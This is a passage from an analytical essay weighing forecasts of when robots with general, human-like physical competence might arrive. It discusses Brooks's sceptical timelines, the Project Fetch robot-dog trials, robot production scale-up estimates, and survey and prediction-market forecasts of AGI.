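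He is right if the aim is a copy of the game's physics. But a game is a good place to develop the method, because researchers can compare the network's predictions with the code. The objection also doesn't apply to models that learn from the real world, because there is no source code to license instead. The *‘robotics’ directory*, an online reading list, includes V-JEPA 2, a model that learns from video, and a world model that Waymo uses to simulate driving. The lack of force data, which Brooks complains about, is a bigger problem for such models, because a network that has only watched hands push pillows has to estimate how hard they pushed.

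Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that are already in commercial use. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has recorded 22 years of robot data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. Its robots combine learning with conventional engineering, and people help when a robot drops a package, which happens a few times an hour. The company then used what it had learned from sorting to train its robots to stack.

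This route could plausibly produce better robots, but only gradually. Ambi adds five or six years of data annually, all of it about parcels, and each new skill has to be close to one the robots already have. Goldberg has a commercial interest in recommending this route, though he also concedes that learning alone will eventually surpass the engineering he defends.

### If AI did the engineering

Brooks does not believe more data would be enough. To lift a frail person safely, a robot has to sense and control forces in ways no current robot can, and he says this requires solving many basic problems of design, materials and engineering. If AI systems could do that engineering, his objection would matter much less.

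The argument that AI-run research could bring embodied AGI sooner rests on how easily software can be copied. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) points out that once a company has trained a powerful AI system, it can run millions of copies. These copies could design hands and touch sensors, write control programs, invent training methods and analyse every failed grasp. Brooks's example of robot mapping gives the argument some support, because progress there depended on having enough researchers, and AI copies could do that work.

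General-purpose models may also help robots without any research on robots. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, told the newsletter Understanding AI that he wasn't worried about tasks that take hours, because he expects general AI companies to solve long-term planning. His company would supply the skills that take five or ten minutes. Planning and skills probably can't be separated so neatly, according to the newsletter, since people often change the plan when they notice something while doing a step.

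Direct evidence is scarce. The best comes from Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), a test of the company's own model, Claude. Anthropic randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. Both had a day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with the dog's ordinary controller, then with a program they had written, and finally without human control. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other completed six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long.

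The factor of two is only a rough indication, because there was just one team on each side. The organisers gave the team without Claude a hint after it had spent hours failing to connect to its robot, which made the difference look smaller. But that team's members used Claude every day at work and were unsettled to lose it, which probably made the difference look larger.

At the time, the model could not do these tasks by itself. Ten months later, a newer version could do most of them. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7 three times. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands.

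| | Four tasks that both teams had finished | Five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 min | Not all completed |
| People with Claude | 181 min | 264 min |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 min 35 s | 12 min 7 s |

The speed is impressive, particularly as Anthropic says it had made no special effort to improve the model at robotics. But these tasks were mostly programming, such as connecting to the camera and detecting the ball. The model could move the robot into position behind the ball but controlled it badly when pushing the ball back, and never completed the fetch. A researcher with more experience of robots wrote a program that succeeded. The model also didn't have to develop the low-level control of the dog's legs, which came with the robot.

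The trials therefore show that AI can already remove much of the tedious work in a robotics laboratory, but not that it can design a hand. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* examines how much hardware research would speed up with more intelligence. It mentions one robot hand with 17 touch sensors and another with 94, a tiny fraction of the number in a human hand.

### How quickly could robots multiply?

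Even if a laboratory built one capable robot, companies would need to build millions to change how most physical work gets done.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They warn against extending that trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Instead, they suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand soars at the end of 2027.

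They compare this with wartime production. American fighter plane production, for example, was growing 1.25-fold a year before demand surged in the Second World War, and then grew 2.8-fold. New robot factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them, and the present supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

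On these assumptions, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Prices would probably fall too. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* assumes a 20% drop in cost with every doubling of production. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, which would cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to roughly $10,000 (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11).

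A fleet of that size would also close Goldberg's gap. If 1.5 million robots ran 16 hours a day, they would record 876 million hours in about five weeks. But nobody would build so many until they were useful, so the first useful ones would have to learn from much less data.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers and workers run the factories. In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought considers what would happen if AI ran the factories instead. Before capable robots exist, AI could direct human workers, watching them through wearable sensors and advising them as they work. Forethought guesses that workers would become twice as productive and firms three times as well run. It also guesses that twice as many people would do manual work once AI had taken over office jobs. Together these changes would raise physical output about tenfold.

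This stage needs no progress in robotics, and it could speed robotics up. AI could direct technicians who build and test robot hands. The cameras workers wore would also record how people do their jobs. If a million workers each recorded 2,000 hours a year, they would produce 876 million hours of video in a little over five months. These recordings would again lack touch data unless the workers also wore touch sensors.

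Forethought estimates that once robots could build robots, their number would double in about a year. One of its methods starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces about half the value of its own buildings and machines. At that rate, it could reproduce them in about two years, and Forethought expects better management by AI to shorten that. The weakness of this method is that most factories make things like food and cars, which cannot make more factories.

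*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, finds that a fully automated economy could double in about a year, or about two years with moderate saving, but only after shifting towards the industries that make machines. It calculates that energy production could not double within the first two years of full automation, and a later part estimates that doubling it would take about four years.

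Economists disagree about how much automation would speed up growth. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that production has always been limited because nobody can manufacture workers, and that AI removes this limit. Jones and Tonetti built a model of the American economy in which automation accelerates growth, but "remarkably" slowly.

Most of these estimates assume that machines can already do human work, so they help predict how quickly embodied general intelligence would spread but are of very little use for predicting when it will arrive.

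### Work that takes real time

Forethought expects physical automation to come later and advance more slowly than automated thinking. It guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with every year or less for AI algorithms.

The other research that Anthropic presents alongside the report by Ilie and colleagues was all done in software. In one project, Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In another, it trained models to do better on tests of their alignment. A computer can check a proof or score a test, so the AI can quickly test whether an idea works, but a new robot finger has to be built before it can be tested.

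Some physical testing is quick. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, engineers need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At ten minutes each, ten robots could finish in a little over two days. Such testing therefore explains little of the ten years Brooks allows for each extra nine of reliability. Most of that time must go on finding out why robots fail and fixing it, and AI could help with both.

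Wear testing is harder to speed up. If a tendon in a robot hand frays after 5,000 hours, testing 100 hands for 50 hours each will not reveal it. One hand has to run nonstop for about seven months. If engineers then change the tendon, they have to start again. They can shorten the test with heavier loads or higher temperatures, but this may cause failures that would never happen in a kitchen.

How much AI could speed up a project depends on the share of its time that has to be physical. If *w* is that share, and AI reduced all the thinking and programming to almost nothing, then

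greatest possible speed-up = 1/*w*.

If half of research time goes to making parts and running tests, AI that sped up only the other half could at most double the pace. Brooks's ten to twenty years from a new idea to a solid demonstration would shrink to five to ten at best, or to one to two if physical work took only a tenth of the time. AI might also reduce the physical work by choosing better experiments or replacing some with simulation. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, nobody knows how much physical trials will limit the pace of research.

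### What would settle it?

People who think data will be enough should publish a prediction of how failures will fall as training data grows, then test it. They could train the same model on two, four and eight times as much data and run it in unfamiliar homes without fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned their robot on every task, so they have not yet shown that such a prediction holds. Failures would also have to become rare enough for the robot to be useful. Generalist said when it released GEN-1 that some jobs need success rates above 99%, according to The Robot Report.

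Showing that AI can speed up hardware development would require repeating Project Fetch with a harder goal. One team of specialists would design a robot hand with AI and another without it, and each team would then build its hand and run it for thousands of hours. If the AI team finished in a fifth of the time, Brooks's estimate of ten to twenty years would look far too long.

Sceptics such as Brooks would also need evidence that robots with good touch sensors stop improving while they are still clumsy, however much data they get. Robotics laboratories could use records of past projects to work out how long people spent waiting for parts and tests. If waiting took up most of the time, even millions of AI engineers would not bring capable hands much sooner.

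If robots get steadily better at handling cards and syringes as they train on more data, that would mainly be evidence against Brooks's predictions about hands. None of these scaling studies measured whether a robot notices that someone is looking in the wrong cupboard. Nobody has published a comparable scaling curve for that ability, and a robot might learn very little about it from 876 million hours of folding and packing.

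## When do other forecasters expect it?

Most forecasts of AGI are about programs, not robots. When the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, 22.3% said AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. A program without a body could meet this definition, so neither answer conflicts with Brooks's forecasts about robots.

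The poll also shows that some researchers expect new ideas much sooner than Brooks does. About 52% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% thought it existed already or would arrive within five years. Those shares total 118%, so at least 18% gave both answers, though that is only about 19 people. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough within five years, whereas Brooks allows ten to twenty years for a new idea to reach a solid laboratory demonstration.

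### Forecasts of desk work

The forecasters who revise their dates most carefully also leave robots out. FutureSearch tracks researchers who have published at least two precise forecasts. Their forecasts roughly share a definition, that AI can do most "purely cognitive labor" better, faster and more cheaply than people.

Forecasts that use this definition often give early dates. The AI Futures Project, a research group that regularly publishes forecasts of AI progress, titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). An intelligence explosion is a rapid improvement in AI that begins once AI systems do the research on their own successors. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a forecasting exercise for 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that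 beats people at every cognitive task.

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks AI is already clever enough in one sense, and that its ability to carry out long tasks is improving fast enough to reach human level near the early end of that range. One reason he gives for a later date is that AI might never manage with written notes in place of real learning and memory. This resembles Brooks's point about an ongoing existence, and the problem would delay a home robot at least as much as an office program.

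Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect AGI much later. The institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. If it does, the experts' median arrival year was 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

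The year 2050 also appears in Brooks's table, but only by coincidence. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That is far more than a six-year-old can do, but it requires no manual skill. An embodied general intelligence with ordinary competence could arrive before such a system or long after it, so the panel's date is neither an upper nor a lower limit on Brooks's.

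The condition matters too. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80%, and half of that chance falls by 2050, then

chance of AGI by 2050 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to be 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065, which suggests about 2057. The date is approximate because the 80% and 2050 figures are medians of separate answers.

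The event the experts were forecasting is that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could happen some time after the system appears. Such questions are easy to misread. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose a scenario isn't giving it a 30% chance of happening. The institute reworded its results after readers objected to how it had presented them.

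Some evidence suggests that the panel is too cautious about software. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimates the longest software task a model can complete with 80% success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a new model from Anthropic at 3 hours 6 minutes. This result is not evidence about whether the same experts would be too cautious about robots.

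### Metaculus with and without a robot

The forecasting platform Metaculus has two questions about AGI, and only the harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020), includes a physical task. The Metaculus user Anthony (2020) wrote the easier one. Each question requires a single system to meet all of its conditions.

| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
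| Conversation | Pass a typed Turing test | Pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, against judges who try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to; do well in a college-entrance maths exam | Answer exam questions in many subjects; solve hard programming problems |
| Other | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions written for people |
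| Median in October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Median in July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The gap between the medians was four years and two months in July 2026. The robotics requirement may explain some of it, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* considers the stronger definition too strict because robotics lags behind. The longer Turing test may also contribute. The exams and programming problems probably add little, since language models are already good at both.

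The gap has also shrunk by a year and a half since October 2025, and more than half of that came from the weaker date moving ten months later. An older copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* shows December 2026. The date probably moved because forecasters doubt that anyone will soon run one system through an old video game and the other tests under the exact rules. Programs improved so much over this period that AI without a body is unlikely to have become harder. The stronger date has been steadier, at July 2032 in August 2025 and September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026.

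Requiring a body therefore adds at most about four or five years to these medians. A version of the stronger question without the model car requirement would give a better estimate.

The stronger question does imply a minimum forecast for robot dexterity, because a system must build the car to meet every condition. The chance that a robot can build the car by a given date must be at least as high as the chance that a system meets every condition by then, so Metaculus forecasters implicitly gave the car at least a 50% chance by October 2032. If passing the long Turing test and building the car were independent and equally likely, each would need a chance of about 71% for a combined chance of 50%, because 0.71 × 0.71 is roughly 0.5.

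That forecast is optimistic compared with Brooks's expectation that robot hands in real use will still be "pathetic" after 2036. It doesn't strictly contradict him, because one robot could build the car in a laboratory, with whatever arms and grippers suited the job, and wouldn't have to find its way around a stranger's kitchen. The question could resolve in 2032 with most of the work needed for embodied general intelligence still to be done.

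Manifold, a site where people bet play money, copies the stronger Metaculus question in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. In April 2026 it showed an expected year of 2036. This differs from the Metaculus forecast partly because Manifold shows an average and Metaculus a median, and a few bets on very late dates raise an average much more than a median. In August 2025, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast ran from November 2027 to December 2041, extending twice as far after the median as before it.

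Metaculus also has a question about robots alone. In July 2026, 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance that a commercially available, general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will cost less than $20,000 before 2030. Unitree's basic humanoid already costs far less, so the outcome depends mainly on how well the robot has to learn. A robot that watched a video and then folded towels badly might count, so Brooks could accept the forecast without changing any of his dates.

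### Every task or every job

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, using responses from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 responses.

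AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence broadly, as AI that can, unaided, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". That includes physical tasks such as fixing a boiler or lifting a patient, though some respondents may have been thinking mainly of computers. The AI Futures Project uses the same term for cognitive tasks only, so its median of 2030 and the AI Impacts figure of 2042 are forecasts of different things.

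AI Impacts also asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which it calls full automation of labour. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results for the earlier rounds.

| Survey round | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

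The two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Yet in the latest round, the forecast for occupations is 56 years later than the one for tasks. The difficulty of physical work can't explain the gap, because both questions include it. Perhaps people asked about occupations picture a nurse or a plumber, while those asked about tasks picture work on a screen. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large.

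The forecast date also depends on the choice of statistics. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalysed the 2023 answers by pooling both questions, fitting more flexible curves to each person's answers, and taking the median forecast instead of the average. The 50% date became 2073, 26 years later than the headline figure of 2047 for tasks. Someone could quote 2047 from this survey to show that researchers expect AGI soon, or 2116 to show the opposite.

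Both columns have moved steadily earlier. In 2016, the 50% date for every task was 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 it was 18 years away. The date for occupations became 66 years earlier in two rounds. Such shifts are a reason to expect earlier dates again in the next round, but also to put little trust in any one date. The survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, and its latest answers predate every robot result of 2025 and 2026.

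The 2023 round also included separate milestones. Three that *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* highlights as at least 50% likely by 2028 are all software: building a website that takes payments, writing a convincing new song by a popular musician, and fine-tuning a language model. A few others were physical, including a two-legged robot beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets and a robot folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee. The humanoid that won the Beijing half-marathon averaged just under 12 minutes for every five kilometres, faster than any person has run that distance, so the running milestone has probably been met. Robots can fold laundry too, but most still do it much more slowly than people.

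### Dates from people who sell robots and chips

The best-known early dates for robots come from people whose companies would profit if customers and investors believed them. In March 2025, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at its developer conference that getting humanoid robots widely used in manufacturing was a "few-years-away" problem, not a five-years-away one. He expected factories to come first because their surroundings are more controlled and the jobs more specific. Nvidia sells the chips that many robots run on and the computers that train them. Huang was talking about factory work, so even if humanoids fill factories by 2030, they need not have any of the understanding in Brooks's last row. But they would disprove Brooks's claim that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away in 2025.

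Elon Musk has given many dates for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. In April 2024, he said on an earnings call that he expected Optimus to be doing useful tasks in Tesla's factory by the end of that year, and that he thought outside customers might be able to buy one by the end of 2025. In January 2026, he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the robots would be doing "simple tasks" in factories by the end of 2026 and would "probably" go on sale to the public by the end of 2027, according to TechCentral's *From care homes to production lines, the robots are coming*.

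Tesla missed the sales date. Both dates moved back by two years in the 21 months between the two statements, so the predicted wait grew slightly. Between those statements, in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks at a Tesla event where Musk promised that they would "walk among you", but Understanding AI concludes that people were apparently controlling them. The robots could physically tend a bar but lacked the software to do it on their own. Even a sale in 2027 would be little evidence of intelligence unless buyers could leave the robot to work by itself.

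Market researchers have also revised their figures, but upward. TechCentral reports that Grand View Research once expected humanoid sales to reach $4.04 billion in 2030, while the new edition of its report implies about $15.3 billion. Part of the increase comes from a change of method. The older edition listed personal assistance and caregiving as the largest use, and the new one lists manufacturing. This shift fits Huang's forecast and means that most of the expected growth is in work that needs little understanding of people.

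Sergey Levine's forecast conflicts most with Brooks's. In September 2025 Levine, a robotics researcher and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his median estimate for a robot that could run a household entirely by itself was about five years, or 2030. He argued that robots will enter a cycle of improvement once they can do useful work, because every job will supply data for the next version. He also thinks a home robot has some advantages over a self-driving car, because it can usually correct a mistake, such as dropping a shirt, and already gets some common sense from models trained on text and pictures.

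This is a better argument than pointing at a demonstration, because it explains how progress could speed up. It is weakest at the start of the cycle, when people have to want robots that still fail often. In April 2025, Levine's company reported success on roughly 50% to 80% of tasks in unfamiliar homes. Even a robot with a 99% chance of completing each chore would fail at least once on about 40% of days if it did 50 chores a day (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39). A family could put up with a badly folded shirt every other day, but not with a pan left on a hot stove. Remote helpers could take over when the robot fails at first, but a robot that relied on them would not meet Levine's condition.

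### Researchers who expect it to take longer

Yann LeCun, who helped to develop deep learning and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, is sceptical of early dates in general. "It almost always takes longer," he told Time, as quoted in JLW Newsletter's *AGI Forecasting*. His main reason is that he doesn't think language models can lead to human-level intelligence, because text leaves out most of what people learn from the world. In his talks he compares the data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he puts the flow of information from the eyes at about two megabytes per second:

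16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 million megabytes, or about 10^14 bytes.

That is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The comparison depends on what one counts, since much of what the eyes send is repetitive. It also doesn't show when embodied AGI will arrive. LeCun wants AI to learn world models from video and other sensory data, and if that works well, robots might improve faster than Brooks expects. LeCun has a commercial interest in this approach because he has founded a company to build such models.

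Robotics researchers tend to give reasons for delay rather than dates. After talking to many of them, the writer of Understanding AI concluded in September 2026 that it would take "many years — maybe even decades" to overcome the remaining problems. Robots still can't learn on the job as a new employee does, or do work that lasts for hours, such as rebuilding an engine. They also have to run for long periods without breaking down, be affordable to repair, and be extremely safe around people. Several of these are ordinary engineering problems that a better AI model would not solve.

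Karol Hausman, another co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the newsletter that people, himself included, are not good at telling which robot feats are impressive. If he is right, Levine's optimism and the researchers' caution both rest on impressions that have often misled roboticists.

Some of the caution comes from people who are enthusiastic about humanoids. Joydeep Biswas, a trustee of RoboCup, told AIhub in November 2026 that the robots' abilities had recently taken off. This year 55 humanoid teams took part, and from 2028 the competition will have only humanoid football. The trustees play a match against the robots every year, which used to be trivial and is now "less easy". But Biswas also says that no working humanoid today could simply take a person's place. RoboCup's long-term goal is to beat the human World Cup winners by the middle of the century, which suggests that its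 founders thought in decades, although the goal is a target rather than a forecast.

Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, doubts that one machine has to do everything. She thinks many robots of different shapes could together match a person's abilities. They would do much of the work without being a single machine that meets the definition of embodied general intelligence, unless one program controlled them all.

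The mood was similar at the Humanoids Summit in California in December 2025, which drew more than 2,000 people, according to O'Brien (2025). Its founder, the venture capitalist Modar Alaoui, said many researchers now expect AI with a body to become normal, and that the open question is how long it will take. Cosima du Pasquier, who co-founded a company that gives robots a sense of touch, said much research remained to be done. She also has a commercial interest, but hers doesn't favour early dates, because her company's product is worth more if robots can't manage with cameras alone.

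"Many years" is very hard to get wrong because it could mean 2032 or 2055. These researchers therefore support Brooks against Musk, but they don't clearly support him against Levine's more cautious colleagues or a forecaster who expects capable home robots in 2040.

### The forecasts side by side

The table gives the middle estimate where there is one.

| Who | Date made | Event | Physical ability required? | Median or range |
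|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting exercise reported by the AI Futures Project | 2025 | AI better than people at every cognitive task | No | 2030 |
| Metaculus, weaker question | July 2026 | Typed Turing test, pronouns, maths and a video game | No | August 2028 |
| Alexander | 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | No | 2034 (50% range 2027 to 2045) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | 2050, if before 2100 (50% range 2039 to 2065) |
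| Metaculus, stronger question | July 2026 | Long Turing test, exams, programming and a model car | Yes, one task | October 2032 |
| Manifold | April 2026 | Same as the stronger Metaculus question | Yes, one task | 2036 (average) |
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Yes | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | Yes | 2098 |
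| Metaculus, robot question | July 2026 | Robot under $20,000 that learns tasks from video | Yes | 74% before 2030 |
| Huang | March 2025 | Humanoids widely used in manufacturing | Yes | Within five years |
| Musk | January 2026 | Optimus on sale to the public | Yes | End of 2027 |
| Levine | September 2025 | Robot that runs a household by itself | Yes | 2030 |

These dates depend at least as much on how high the forecaster sets the standard, and on who was asked, as on whether the forecast requires physical ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's date is among the latest even though it involves no robot, and Levine's, which involves a very capable one, is among the earliest.

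### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the apparent disagreement with Brooks is about definitions. Alexander could be right that AI will be able to do nearly all knowledge work by 2034, Huang could be right about factories, and Brooks could still be right about the dog and the six-year-old. None of the forecasts in the table is about whether a robot understands itself or other people. The long Turing test comes closest, but it tests conversation, and language models are much better at talking about people's beliefs than at acting on them.

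Some of the disagreement remains after the definitions are sorted out. Levine and Brooks both mean a machine that does physical work in a home, and they have seen much the same robots. Levine takes the recent gains as evidence that robots will soon be good enough to learn from their own work. Brooks thinks these robots are learning from the wrong data and that their skills won't extend to jobs that need touch. More evidence could change either man's mind. A robot that ran an unfamiliar household for a month without remote help would strongly support Levine's view, while Brooks's would gain support if robots in thousands of homes kept making the same mistakes year after year.

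Forecasters who agree on what today's robots lack can still disagree about how fast robots will improve. The AI Futures Project expects AI to accelerate its own development, which could also speed up robotics research. Brooks expects new ideas and reliable hardware to take as long as they usually have. Forecasters also disagree about how quickly working machines will be adopted. Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them, and notes that personal computers took about twenty years to spread through most jobs. Brooks writes that the technologies that reshaped the world's economy each took over 50 years of continuous large-scale use. That history is a good reason to expect robots to spread slowly, but it doesn't show when a laboratory will build the first one that can do what a person does.
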